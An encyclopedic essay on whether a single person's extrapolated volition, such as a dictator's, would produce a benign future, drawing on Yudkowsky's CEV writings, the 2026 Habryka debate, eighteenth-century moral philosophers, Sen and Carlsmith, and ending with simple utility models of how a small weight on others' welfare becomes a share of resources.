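# Whether one person's extrapolated volition would be benign, and the part sympathy plays

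## Extrapolated volition and what would make one person's benign

A person's extrapolated volition is what that person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments and understood themselves better. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the term in 2004, while looking for a goal that people could safely give to a machine far more capable than they are. He had all of humanity in mind, but writers have since debated how everyone else would fare if one person's extrapolated volition alone settled how the long future went. Some expect other people to do well under almost anyone, even someone ruthless, because almost everyone cares a little about somebody else. Others expect that hatred, love of domination or indifference would survive reflection in a fair number of people and decide the outcome.

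### Fred, the diamond and Steve

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, starts with Fred, who faces two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, and Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which he still wants box B. A helper who knew where the diamond was and gave Fred box A would have followed his request without helping him. Yudkowsky explains that Fred will be disappointed and wish he had chosen differently, that he wanted the box with the diamond all along, and that he would have asked for box B if he had known the diamond was there.

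All the explanations agree here, but they could conflict in other cases. If someone altered Fred's brain so that he felt content with an empty box, he would feel no disappointment or regret, but he still would not have his diamond.

The box example also makes extrapolation look easier than it is. Yudkowsky next imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks what Fred would want the code of a powerful AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education, and answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Small differences in his life would lead him to write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of the educated versions of himself. Some of his present wishes still carry over. He would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips, even though he has never heard of either.

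Yudkowsky describes the extrapolation in several clauses, three of which apply directly to a single person. "Knew more" covers the diamond example. "Thought faster", which Yudkowsky stretches to include thinking better, covers a man who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks, but who would find and prefer a simpler method if he spent another week on the problem. The third, "were more the people we wished we were", matters most for the question of cruelty, and Yudkowsky explains it with a second story about Fred.

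Suppose Fred has decided to kill Steve because, he says, Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. An observer who could read Fred's mind would find that he hated Steve first and came up with this reason later. The observer would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a proper reason to kill. Fred hopes to grow one day into a being of pure energy who hates nobody, and this hope will deepen over the years, even after he learns that such beings are a myth. The observer could then work out that Fred, with less hatred in him, would disown the plan and be horrified at his earlier self. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

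The result depends on the desires Yudkowsky gives Fred. Extrapolation removes Fred's hatred of Steve because Fred already wishes to be rid of it. A different Fred might be proud of hating Steve and think less of himself on days when he forgets to. More facts might still change his mind, if he is wrong about what Steve did. But his wish to be a better person would give the extrapolation no reason to remove the hatred, and may even strengthen it, since the man this Fred wishes he were hates Steve more steadily. Before working out what Fred's volition favours, Yudkowsky's procedure also determines which of his desires Fred wants it to count, and this step could likewise remove the hatred in the first Fred and protect it in the second. Yudkowsky thinks it unlikely that most people lack any yearning to be better, but admits that the intuition behind this guess is worthless as reasoning.

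A later page on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, restates the idea. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sorts the changes into three directions: more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more insight into oneself with some added self-control. It illustrates them with more everyday examples. A friend asks for orange juice, there is none, and you bring lemonade. Someone wants revenge on the Capulets until a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations changes their mind. Someone campaigns against green shoes for what feel like kind reasons, then sees a printout of their own emotions, finds bitterness towards people who wear them, and drops the cause. The page leaves open which parts of a person should control the others, and that is the difficulty with the Fred who is proud of his hatred.

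### Spread, muddle and distance

Some extrapolations deserve more trust than others, and Yudkowsky proposed three measures of the difference, which he called ad hoc and expected to replace.

Spread is unpredictability in what a person would want. You might be certain to want a banana tomorrow, or you might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting one, depending on things that nobody can compute. More serious wishes can be uncertain in the same way. If a person had a 70 per cent chance of becoming generous after reflection and a 30 per cent chance of becoming vindictive, there would be no single thing that this person would want.

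Muddle is self-contradiction: give the man a banana and he does not want it, withhold it and he complains.

Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At a short distance, they would agree as soon as they heard the explanation, as Fred would about box B. At a medium distance, as with sparing Steve, they would need long education and argument, after which the conclusion would seem obvious. At a long distance, they would find the wish incomprehensible.

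Yudkowsky wanted these measures to restrain the AI. A distant or uncertain extrapolation should carry much more weight when it warns against something than when it recommends something. If the uncertainty is too large, the AI should leave the matter pending, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess. Arguments over whether a given ruler's volition is benign mostly assume that the extrapolation returns an answer, and dispute what the answer would be.

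### One person's volition and humanity's

Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, is Yudkowsky's proposal for acting on many people's extrapolated volitions at once. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarizes it as an AI doing what people now living would want after extrapolation, to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. The AI would protect people from being made into paperclips by another AI if nearly everyone turned out to want that, but it would leave pizza toppings alone because people would go on disagreeing about them. Strength of feeling also counts, so a small group that strongly opposed cruelty to animals could prevent it if the rest of humanity cared little either way.

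People often write "CEV" when they mean one person's extrapolated volition. *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad* (Oliver Habryka, 2026), the post that set off the recent debate, uses the term this way in its title.

Two of the safeguards in CEV do not carry over to one person's extrapolated volition. The first is the demand for agreement. In a group, a wish to torment people meets opposition from those who would hate to see it granted, although Yudkowsky concedes that a selfish majority might outvote a kind minority. With one person, there is nobody to object. The second is the clause "had grown up farther together". Yudkowsky wanted the model to include other people, rather than extrapolate the person you would become alone in a padded cell, partly because company helps to make people nice. An extrapolation of one ruler could include that ruler's dealings with others, but someone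 would have to decide which others, and whether they could speak freely.

Yudkowsky rejected individual volitions as a starting point, but the scheme he was considering gave every person their own wish. He objected that the programmers would have to permanently fix the rules for how those wishes interact, leaving people no way to revise them together later. Arbital describes handing the world to one person or one circle of friends as being a jerk to everyone else.

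### What the lack of a formal definition does to predictions

Nobody has a full formal definition of extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky wrote that the AI takes what it knows of Fred's brain, does "something complicated", and produces an account of what Fred wants. The complicated step is the extrapolation procedure, the exact rule for deriving a person's considered wishes from the person as they are. He warned that the label guarantees nothing, since one could also give it to a process that imagines Fred as a potted plant and interprets the waving of the leaves. When a reader asked how actual extrapolation would work, Yudkowsky described a detailed model of the person's mind that would estimate what opinions they would hold if they were given new knowledge, thought for a year, and then grew up for another fifty years. This describes the aim but leaves most of the rule open, including the order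 in which learning and self-change take place. According to Arbital, even "know more" is a complicated and value-laden term.

So every forecast of what someone would want on reflection is a guess, based on ordinary psychology, about the output of a procedure that nobody can run. There may also be no single right answer. Yudkowsky allowed that different reasonable starting definitions might settle into different stable end points, and two people who disagree about a dictator's volition may have different procedures in mind. Habryka, for instance, imagines a ruler who has everything he wants, no longer needs to hold on to power, can learn any fact, and can choose to become smarter and wiser. That ruler lives through the process and could decline parts of it, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure makes a prediction about a person, who has no chance to turn down the education.

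There is also a risk of choosing a procedure that guarantees the answer. Any workable procedure has to exclude some influences, such as Arbital's example of spiralling patterns of pixels that would change a viewer's mind by hacking the brain. Someone must then decide which changes of mind count as learning. If only changes towards kindness count, everybody's extrapolated volition is benign by definition, and we learn nothing about people. Yudkowsky considered and rejected a procedure that extrapolates compassion but leaves out hatred, arguing that the preference for compassion is itself a human judgement, which the extrapolation ought to find in people. To have content, a claim about one person should either hold across the procedures that a fair-minded critic would accept or be limited to a stated procedure.

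### Four standards for "benign"

"Benign" needs a standard as well, and disputants who seem to contradict each other are sometimes using different ones. Four cover most of what they mean:

1. Better than an empty universe: the future contains more that is worth having than worth avoiding.
2. Better than a future run on non-human values: it beats what an AI with aims of its own, or an extrapolated animal, would do with the same resources.
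3. Acceptable to everyone now alive.
4. Close to what the reader would want on reflection.

Habryka argues for the first two comparisons on the list. He compares the ruler's values with "nothingness or inhuman values", and his examples of the latter are a random non-human mammal and a current language model left to its own devices. He says that another man's extrapolated values would not be as good for him as his own, so he does not claim that the ruler meets the standard of closeness to one's own wishes.

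Neither comparison sets a fixed standard. How an outcome compares with an empty universe depends on how much weight one gives to suffering; a commenter under Habryka's post would rather have no future than a newly created paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physics permits. How it compares with non-human values depends on the AI. An AI that makes only paperclips leaves the universe about as good as empty, but one that has absorbed a good deal of human decency is much harder to improve on, and another commenter would rather gamble on a virtuous AI than on most people.

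No outcome can be literally acceptable to everyone alive. Yudkowsky's character Dennis, for example, thinks it only fair that he should own the world, so no outcome will satisfy both him and his neighbours. Yudkowsky suggests striking your own name out of any advice you give and seeing what general policy you would still recommend. Whether CEV itself respects people's consent remains in dispute. In *Holly Elmore Picks a FIGHT With Eliezer Yudkowsky!?*, a debate from autumn 2026, Liron Shapira maintains that consent is already part of the framework. His guest Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replies that Yudkowsky never properly reckoned with it. Extrapolating one person's volition includes no built-in requirement for other people's consent, which counts only if that person, on reflection, wants it to.

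Arbital sets out a theory that supports comparing the dictator's future with the reader's own considered wishes. On this theory, a speaker who asks what is right is asking what their own extrapolated volition would favour, and a pill that made them want to kill people would not make killing right. A dictator's approval of his own future therefore does not settle whether anyone else should approve of it. Readers cannot run the extrapolation on themselves either, so they can only estimate how much the dictator's future differs from the one they would want.

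An outcome can pass both comparisons and fail the rest. Suppose a ruler's considered wish is to settle the galaxy with trillions of his descendants, who lead long, varied and happy lives. The people alive today live comfortably on Earth but are not allowed to leave, vote or have children. Nobody is tortured. On most views this is far better than an empty universe or a galaxy of paperclips. But many of the people on Earth would reject it, and it is far from what a reader who still cared about self-government after reflection would want.

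### The exchange of 2026

Habryka, who leads the team behind the discussion forum LessWrong, published his post in April 2026. For a thought experiment about reflection, he picked a ruler whom his readers would regard as a bad man, and agreed that the man had done terrible things. He claims that the traits people call evil in a dictator or a swindler do not spoil reflection so badly that extrapolating a non-human mind would turn out better. He does not claim that all minds reach the same morality as they grow wiser. He expects most animals and most AI systems to end up somewhere very different, and allows that human beings might diverge from one another too. Some readers objected in the comments, including Thane Ruthenis, who wrote that plenty of people enjoy terrorising others for its own sake, and rated the prospect of this ruler controlling a powerful AI as worse than extinction. *Many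 individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, a separate reply published on 6 May, grants that most people would become benevolent if they had godlike knowledge and control over themselves, but very roughly estimates that between 5 and 50 per cent would go on valuing other people's suffering.

The dispute matters in practice because, if engineers learn to make a very capable AI that reliably does what its operator says, the operator's wishes could end up governing a great deal. *The Silent Consensus*, an essay from late 2026 on where advanced AI may lead, mentions a small number of people holding extraordinary power over a disempowered mass as one possible result. Habryka was arguing against the view that America should build powerful AI before China can, even if that means not slowing down. If nearly anyone's considered wishes would lead to something better than an empty universe, there is less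 reason to race a rival and more reason to make sure that AI does not escape human control altogether. But if many people's wishes would not, keeping certain people out of sole control might justify accepting a larger risk that AI escapes human control.

The argument concerns a ruler's extrapolated volition, but an obedient AI would act on his actual decisions. He could own one for centuries without ever asking it a serious question about his own values. Zach Stein-Perlman raised this in the comments, and thought there was a good chance that the ruler would not use the technology for deep reflection. Habryka found that hard to believe of a competent man with a very long life ahead of him. But Habryka accepted that most of the ways such a ruler might actually come to power would go much worse than the case he was describing, and said that his argument did not cover them.

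### The argument in four premises

Habryka wrote quickly and did not set his case out step by step. Its parts, together with an assumption about scale that it needs, fit into four premises:

1. Nearly everyone has some sympathy, in the sense of wanting things to go well for someone else for that person's own sake.
2. This sympathy survives reflection.
3. With vast resources, even a little sympathy yields a real share for others.
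4. Cruelty does not outweigh that share.

Habryka supports the claim about sympathy with evidence from everyday life. Powerful people, including bad ones, have friends, people they love and countries they want to see prosper. But affection for friends doesn't amount to concern for strangers, and the argument that people outside the ruler's circle would benefit depends on the ruler having at least a little of that concern.

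The claim that sympathy lasts is a separate one, because a person might come to see their soft-heartedness as a weakness and wish it away, as Fred wishes away his hatred.

A ruler with only a little sympathy could still give others a real share if he controlled enough, since one part in a million of a galaxy is a hundred thousand stars or more. But this also requires him to want more good for others as more becomes possible. Ruthenis doubted that a selfish ruler would, and suggested he might store nearly everything to prolong his own life and keep up a small court in which everyone lives at his whim.

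Habryka's main point about cruelty is that a ruler has only so many existing enemies to take revenge on. For cruelty to outweigh the good in a very large future, the ruler would have to create enormous numbers of new victims, and Habryka thinks few people would want this after reflection.

If all four premises are true, they support a verdict on the two comparative standards but leave the others open. For example, the ruler may keep humanity comfortable on Earth while his descendants take the galaxy. His sympathy has lasted, he has given others a share and he is not cruel, but the people he rules have no vote.

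## Sympathy and what it is concerned with

Philosophers defended the claim that nobody is wholly without sympathy long before anyone applied it to rulers with powerful machines. The best-known defences come from eighteenth-century Britain, where several writers argued against the view that every kind act is really self-interested. They granted that most people care far more about themselves than about others, and they made only modest claims about sympathy.

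### How little the classical claim asks for

The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), asks whether a man out walking would tread on someone's gouty toes as readily as on the hard pavement. The walker has no quarrel with this person and gains nothing either way. Hume expects every reader to say that the walker would avoid the toes. If so, the walker gives some weight to another person's pain even when it doesn't affect his own interests.

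Hume thinks that people's kinder feelings, even if too weak to move a finger, will produce a "cool preference" for what helps mankind over what harms it when everything else is equal. He assumes only that there is "some particle of the dove, kneaded into our frame" alongside the wolf and the serpent. He leaves aside the old dispute about how much benevolence and how much self-love people have, because the evidence on both sides is scattered and open to many interpretations.

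Hume needed to assume only weak sympathy because he was mainly explaining moral judgement. People praise justice and loyalty in strangers long dead, from whom they can gain nothing. Hume argues that they do so because these qualities are useful to society, and that nobody could be pleased by a means to an end they didn't care about. Sympathy too weak to make anyone act is enough to explain this praise, but it may not be enough to make a ruler give anything up.

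In *Of Sympathy*, the opening chapter of his *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith writes that even the greatest ruffian is "not altogether without" pity for other people's misery. He argues that we can't sense our brother's pain when he is on the rack, so we imagine ourselves in his place and feel a weaker version of it. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and sways for the same reason. On this account, how strongly we feel depends on how vividly we picture the sufferer, so a ruler who never visits his prisons may feel very little for the people held there.

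Both men rely on what readers will find in themselves, which is decent evidence about ordinary readers but not about rare people. If one person in two hundred felt nothing about treading on someone's gouty toes, nearly all of Hume's readers could examine their own feelings honestly and never learn of it. Experiments that measure generosity can provide better evidence than introspection, though they rarely include tyrants.

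Joseph Butler's sermon *Upon Compassion*, from the 1720s, starts from the idea that a person's own interest and the good of others generally coincide. This is true for most people because they depend on their neighbours. A ruler whose machines did all the work would need nobody, so his kindness would have to come from affection alone.

Butler argues in the same sermon that such affection isn't mysterious, because if people have any appetite besides self-love, they could just as well have one for the good of others. Someone enjoys a friend's success because they already wanted the friend to succeed, so the enjoyment doesn't show that they were seeking their own pleasure.

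Butler also observed that people feel compassion for distress much more generally than delight in prosperity. The difference could matter a good deal over a very long future. A ruler whose sympathy was all pity would have a strong reason to end famine and disease, but once nobody was suffering, he would have little reason to make good lives better or to add more of them. Pity can also fail while people are still suffering. In his second sermon on compassion, Butler called it an advocate within us that gets the miserable a hearing, but he conceded that it sometimes makes people turn away from them instead, which he considered an abuse of the feeling. A ruler who reacted this way could have the miserable moved out of sight.

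### Whether malice is a motive of its own

Hume also doubted that pure cruelty exists. He wrote that "absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice" has perhaps never had a place in any human breast. A creature that had it would dislike whatever helped mankind and enjoy whatever harmed it. Hume argued that if the emperor Nero's cruelty had been entirely voluntary, and not the effect of constant fear and resentment, Nero would have steadily approved of his brutal henchman Tigellinus over his more humane advisers, Seneca and Burrus. The example is more awkward than Hume admits, because Nero did eventually give Burrus's post to Tigellinus and order Seneca to kill himself. Hume would have to attribute much of this conduct to fear and resentment.

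In *Upon Resentment and Forgiveness of injuries*, Butler explains how creatures with some natural kindness could arrive at malice. He separates sudden anger, a reflex against harm, from settled resentment, a response to wrongdoing. A person who reads a made-up story about a villain wants the villain punished, though the villain has done nothing to the reader. Butler regards this resentment as a kind of fellow-feeling on behalf of the whole species, and thinks it useful because without it pity would often prevent people from punishing murderers.

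Butler considers malice and revenge abuses of resentment. People imagine an injury that never happened, or exaggerate a real one. They blame someone who caused harm innocently, or want far more punishment than the act deserves. Some inflict pain merely to satisfy their resentment. He adds that resentful people often refuse to be corrected, however plain the mistake. On his account, people want wrongdoers to suffer partly because they care about the victims. Sympathy may therefore not keep a ruler gentle, since one with strong feelings for his own people may want terrible things for those who hurt them.

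The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer, writing in 1840, traced every human action to three basic motives, egoism, malice and compassion, acting alone or in pairs. Egoism aims at one's own good and has no natural limit. He wrote that many a man would kill another simply to grease his boots with the victim's fat, then wondered whether this was really an exaggeration. But an egoist hurts people as a means and has no reason to continue once it no longer benefits him, whereas a malicious person wants the hurt itself and may accept losses to bring it about.

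Schopenhauer believed that people are born with these motives in very unequal proportions, and that the proportions never change. In his view, a teacher can show a malicious man that hurting others will do him more harm than good, but the man will still want to hurt them. If this is right, extrapolating such a man's volition might only produce a better-informed version of him. Part of Schopenhauer's evidence is that old people, who have had a lifetime of moral instruction, are no better on average than young ones. This is some evidence about the effects of moral instruction and ordinary experience, but very weak evidence about what a person would want with far more knowledge and self-understanding than anyone has had.

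He thought everyone had at least traces of all three motives, so he accepted that ruthless people have some compassion. He differed from Hume over what other motives they have. If cruelty always grows out of fear, envy or injury, a ruler with nothing left to fear might stop wanting to be cruel. But if some people simply want others to suffer, making them safe will not remove that desire, and a vast future would give them as much opportunity to act on it as on their kindness.

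### Empathy, sympathy and commitment

Smith caused some confusion by extending the word "sympathy" from pity to fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and gratitude. Much of what he describes is now called empathy, which means grasping or sharing what another person feels. The argument about rulers depends on a different sense of sympathy, which is wanting things to go well for someone for that person's own sake.

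A person can have a great deal of empathy without any sympathy. An interrogator, for example, may read his prisoner well. He notices that the man bears pain steadily but goes pale at the mention of his daughter. He can tell a real faint from a pretended one, and he knows when an hour of kindness will make the next hour worse. He understands the prisoner's feelings accurately and uses everything he understands to hurt him, so he causes more suffering than a less perceptive man would.

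An interrogator may share some of his prisoner's distress. If he only dislikes the sensation, he can leave the room and have an assistant take over. He has sympathy only if he wants the pain to stop for the prisoner's sake, which gives him a reason to stop it even when he can't hear it. So a dictator's charm, or his skill at sensing what the people around him feel, is weak evidence that he wishes them well. It would be stronger evidence if he had helped someone who could never repay him or find out who had helped.

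Sympathy also differs from acting on principle, which the economist Amartya Sen calls commitment in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools". In his example, you learn about the torture of other people. Your response is sympathy if the knowledge makes you feel sick, and commitment if you feel no worse off but think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it.

Sen illustrates the difference between sympathy and commitment with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and is indignant when he takes the large apple. The second boy asks which one the first would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. Sen comments that the first boy would have lost nothing if he had wanted the small apple out of sympathy. His anger suggests that he would have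 taken it out of commitment to a rule of good manners, and that he expected the other boy to keep the rule too.

Sen defines sympathy as concern for others that affects the sympathiser's own welfare. This is narrower than wanting someone's good for their sake, since a person could want a stranger to recover without feeling any better when it happened. Sen distinguishes sympathy from commitment, a motive that forecasts about rulers tend to leave out. A ruler who felt nothing for a province might still leave it in peace because he had given his word. Another might believe that traitors must die, and have an old friend executed while pitying him. Even if we knew how much sympathy a ruler had, we would not know which of his principles would override it.

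### A ruler who loves his people and overrides them

A ruler who wants things to go well for his subjects may still disagree with them about what "well" means. Smith describes a mild form of this. A man who has lost his reason may laugh and sing, unaware that anything is wrong, while the people watching pity him more than they pity almost anyone else. They respond to what they imagine they would feel in his condition, which he does not feel himself.

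Suppose a ruler loves his subjects and has concluded, after long thought, that a good life is calm, healthy and free from disappointment. One woman wants to spend ten years on an opera that will probably fail and will make her miserable while she writes it. He takes away her paper and gives her a house by the sea. A group of friends want to sail to another star, but he grounds their ship because one such voyage in ten ends in death. He abolishes elections because they make people anxious. He keeps nothing for himself, and would be heartbroken if any of his subjects fell ill. By his measure, they are better off than any people in history, but most of them would vote to remove him if they could.

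Another ruler might feel far less affection and still hand over the paper and the ship because people had asked for them. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI, discusses this kind of regard in *Being nicer than Clippy*. Clippy is an imagined AI that wants only to fill the universe with paperclips. Carlsmith argues that being nice involves giving other agents' preferences some weight in their own right. If aliens do not want to die, that alone is a reason not to kill them, whatever one thinks of how they live.

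Caring about happiness in general does not provide this reason. As Carlsmith points out, someone who wanted only as much pleasure as possible, and who had enough power, would find living human bodies an inefficient use of matter. Although he would be pursuing something good, he would kill everyone and replace them with something built for pleasure.

Carlsmith also describes two ways of representing other people's good. One is a table of agents, which records how each would rank the possible worlds after reflection. The other is a table of beings whose lives can go well or badly, which records how good each world would be for each of them. The contents of the tables can differ, although they look the same on a whiteboard and are easy to confuse. For example, Bob may want his sister not to suffer even if he will never hear about it. Her suffering then lowers a world in Bob's ranking without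 making his own life worse.

The best act can depend on which table is used. Suppose a helper can give Bob and Sally five units of pleasure each, or give nine to Sally alone. Bob cares mostly about Sally's pleasure, and so does Sally. Both would choose nine for Sally, even after reflection. A helper who adds up welfare would give them five each, because ten units is more than nine, although neither Bob nor Sally wants that.

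Someone also has to fill in the welfare table, and when one man rules everyone, he fills it in using his own view of what makes a life good. People can report their wishes, but those reports don't establish that calm is good for the composer or that opera is bad for her.

Carlsmith rejects the pure form of the rule that a benign ruler should give people whatever they would want on reflection. His most forceful objection concerns sadists. He imagines a great many of them scattered across the universe, all wanting someone to suffer in one patch of desert that none of them will ever see. The victim's wish not to suffer is stronger than any single sadist's wish, but if it is a million times as strong, a million and one sadists outweigh it. A rule that adds up preferences by strength would then recommend torture, even though none of the sadists would ever know whether it took place.

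The obvious repair, leaving out sadistic wishes, requires someone to decide which wishes deserve to count, though much of the rule's appeal was that it spared the helper from imposing his own will. The table of preferences gives him no grounds for the decision. The numbers could be exactly the same if the sadists were paperclip enthusiasts who wanted the desert turned into paperclips, and the victim were a conservationist who wanted it left as sand. The case with the sadists is worse because of the suffering, which the table doesn't record.

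Carlsmith still thinks that other people's wishes should carry some weight. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who mainly want to use their own resources to make paperclips. He thinks a liberal society should let them fill their garages in peace, but should step in when someone tortures a child in his own living room. On this view, the ruler who loves his subjects should not confiscate the composer's paper. Carlsmith admits that deciding where to draw the line takes work, and that people would have to draw on particular human values to do it.

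Both rulers could therefore pass a test for sympathy. The one who loves his subjects probably produces a benign outcome if that only means something better than an empty universe, but he does badly if everyone alive must accept it. The one who grants wishes may satisfy more people, unless many of them want to hurt one another.

### Why another kind of mind might lack it

Hume thought it needless to ask why people have fellow-feeling, since inquiry into causes has to stop somewhere. Yudkowsky tries to explain it in "Sympathetic Minds" (2009). He argues that empathy arises because another person's brain is too complicated to predict from the outside, so people use their own as a stand-in. He points to mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. He looks for the source of sympathy in human evolution, in which creatures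 who lived among possible allies did well by caring about their friends.

An AI built to maximise paperclips would have no such history. It could predict people accurately without putting itself in their place, and cooperate with them as long as that produced more paperclips. Being intelligent would not make it wish them well. Carlsmith reports that Yudkowsky thinks niceness is specific to humans, or at least to evolved creatures. Carlsmith allows that this may be so but does not pursue the question.

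If Yudkowsky is right, Habryka has some reason to rank a bad man's considered wishes above those of an inhuman mind, because the man probably inherited a capacity for sympathy that the other mind never had. But evolution doesn't guarantee that every person has this capacity. Where most people are trusting and kind, a few who feel no sympathy can do well by exploiting the rest, so the process that produced sympathy could also have preserved a minority who lack it.

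Even if sympathy evolved because it helped people gain allies, a ruler who no longer needs allies would not necessarily stop caring about others. A feeling can outlast the advantage that produced it. People love adopted children and elderly dogs without asking what their ancestors would have gained from it. However, someone might still decide someday to get rid of such a feeling.

### What the first premise requires

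The premise that nearly everyone has some sympathy requires much less than love of mankind. Suppose we write a ruler's preferences as a sum:

*what he values for himself + w₁ × (how well things go for person 1) + w₂ × (how well things go for person 2) + …*

Each *w* is the weight he gives to one other person for that person's own sake. The premise needs at least some of these weights to be above zero. A weight of one-millionth would do, meaning he would give up one unit of his own good to bring the other person more than a million of the same units. He need not weigh people equally or feel warmth towards them. He also need not respect their wishes, since "how well things go" may follow his own idea of a good life.

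Read strictly, Hume's cool preference is slightly too weak for the premise, which needs a man who would take an extra step to avoid treading on another's gouty toes. Hume guarantees the preference's effect only where everything else is equal, so a man might avoid the toes when both paths are equally convenient, yet refuse the extra step. His sympathy would affect his choice only when his own interests didn't favor either option. If he can find some trivial use of his own for every star, that will never happen, and other people will get nothing.

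It also leaves most of the weights unspecified. The same ruler could give his daughter a large positive weight, most strangers zero and his enemies a negative one, so that he counts their losses as gains. Hume's example of the gouty toes is more useful evidence about strangers than Habryka's examples of friends and loved ones, because the walker needs no tie to the man he spares. The example does require that the walker have no quarrel with the man, and a dictator may have quarrels with a great many people after decades in power.

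## How a small concern for others becomes a share of resources

A ruler can put some weight on other people's good and still give them nothing, just as Hume's walker might refuse to take the extra step. How much he gives depends on the size of that weight, how much he owns, and how quickly additional resources lose their value to him. In a small model that separates these factors, the last matters most.

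Suppose he owns *R* units of resources. He keeps *x* of them and spends the remaining *y* on everyone else, whom the model treats as a single recipient. He gives their good a weight *a*, which is 0.01 in the examples, so a gain to others matters to him a hundredth as much as the same gain to himself. He chooses the split he likes best. If he keeps some units and gives some away, the last unit he keeps must be worth as much to him as the last unit he gives away, because otherwise he would move a unit from one side to the other.

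### One weight, four answers

If a ruler values every unit of resources equally, however many he has, his satisfaction can be written as *x + ay*, where *x* is the number of units he keeps, *y* is the good his gifts do others, and *a* is the weight he gives that good, here 0.01. Each unit he keeps adds 1 and each unit he gives away adds 0.01, so he keeps everything, even if he owns a galaxy. He would give units away only if they did others far more good than they did him. If a unit did others 200 times as much good, giving it away would add 2, and he would give everything away.

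Most people's wants don't work like this, since a second palace adds less than the first. Economists often model this with the natural logarithm, which rises by the same amount each time a holding doubles. Let his satisfaction be *ln x + a ln y*, where *x* is what he keeps, *y* is what others get, and *a* is the weight he gives to others. An extra unit is then worth 1/*x* to him if he keeps it and *a*/*y* if he gives it away. He is most satisfied when these are equal, which happens at *y = ax*. Others then get *a*/(1 + *a*) of the total, or about 1 per cent if *a* is 0.01. This share doesn't depend on the size of the total, so it is the same for a village headman as for the owner of a galaxy.

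This form assumes its conclusion. As *y* approaches zero, *ln y* falls without limit, so a man who puts any weight above zero on others would find giving them nothing infinitely bad. Nobody who doubts that ruthless people share resources would accept that premise.

The formula *ln x + a ln(1 + y)* removes the problem because a gift of zero now adds zero. The first unit he gives is worth *a* to him and the last unit he keeps is worth 1/*R*, so he gives something only if *a* is greater than 1/*R*. With a weight of 0.01, he must own more than 100 units before he gives anything. Above that threshold, others get (*aR* − 1)/(1 + *a*) units, or about 9,900 if he owns a million. If the 1 in the formula stands for what other people already have, *R* is how many times richer he is than all of them together. A man with a weight of one-millionth would then have to be more than a million times richer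 than everyone else combined before he gave anything. No king has come near that, but someone who owned a galaxy of a hundred billion stars while everyone else lived around one of them would far exceed it.

The most generous result comes from a ruler who gets less satisfaction from each extra unit he keeps, but the same satisfaction from each unit he gives away. His satisfaction is *ln x + ay*, where *x* is what he keeps, *y* is what others receive, and *a* is 0.01. He keeps units until 1/*x* falls to *a*, which happens at 100 units, and gives away the rest. Out of a million units, other people get 99.99 per cent. With fewer than 100 units he would give nothing, so a man could seem selfish while he was poor and give away almost everything once he was rich enough, without any change of character.

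The result reverses if his concern for others levels off but his desire for more for himself does not, as in *x + a ln(1 + y)*. With a weight of 0.01, others then get nothing, however wealthy he is. The table gives the share that goes to others at that weight.

| His satisfaction | R = 50 | R = 1,000 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x + ay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ln x + a ln y | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
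| ln x + a ln(1 + y) | 0 | 0.89% | 0.99% |
| ln x + ay | 0 | 90% | 99.99% |
| x + a ln(1 + y) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### From populations to a single ruler

The argument that a small concern for others can do a great deal of good began as a claim about whole societies. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, asks whether a good future would come mainly from people seeking good lives for themselves or from altruists trying to make the world good. He thinks the altruists would produce most of the value even if they controlled only 1 per cent of the resources. Self-interested people have little reason to create as many new people as they could, or to make sure that those people enjoy being alive, and might end up surrounded by automation that experiences nothing. Altruists would use their 1 per cent to create happy people, and Christiano considers a world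 with twice as many happy people twice as good. For a reader who agrees with that valuation, the 1 per cent in the logarithmic cases is already a great deal.

Christiano also expected altruists to end up with far more than 1 per cent, because people who care about the distant future save and build for it, and so should eventually own most of what there is. Their long-range wishes also seemed mostly decent to him. Few people want a significant fraction of civilisation's resources for themselves, and wanting one's own nation to flourish isn't so different from wanting people to flourish. He guessed that a bargain among everyone's long-term wishes would be perhaps ten times worse than a future run on his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He admitted that he was judging mostly from academics and intellectuals.

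Most of this optimism about altruists' growing influence does not apply to a lone ruler, because he has no impatient rivals to outlast and need not bargain with anyone. If he is one of the few people who want most of civilisation's resources for themselves, there will be no majority to correct him.

In one respect, though, concentrated wealth makes weak concern for others more effective. In *Moral public goods*, Christiano imagines a kingdom of a million peasants and a thousand nobles, in which each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants. Everyone's welfare is the logarithm of their income, and each noble cares about himself as much as about all the peasants together. A coin is worth 10,000 times more to a peasant than to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about himself, so he keeps it. Yet a 1 per cent levy on all the nobles would raise every peasant's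 income by a tenth, and each noble would value that gain about nine times as much as his own loss. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the point to future people who care somewhat about moral causes but more about selfish ones, and who could all gain by agreeing to fund the moral causes together.

A single owner doesn't need anyone else's agreement to give. If one man had the income of all thousand nobles and the same feelings as they do, he would give 45 per cent of it to the peasants. He would keep everything only if he cared about all the peasants together less than a tenth as much as about himself, because his income is ten times their combined income.

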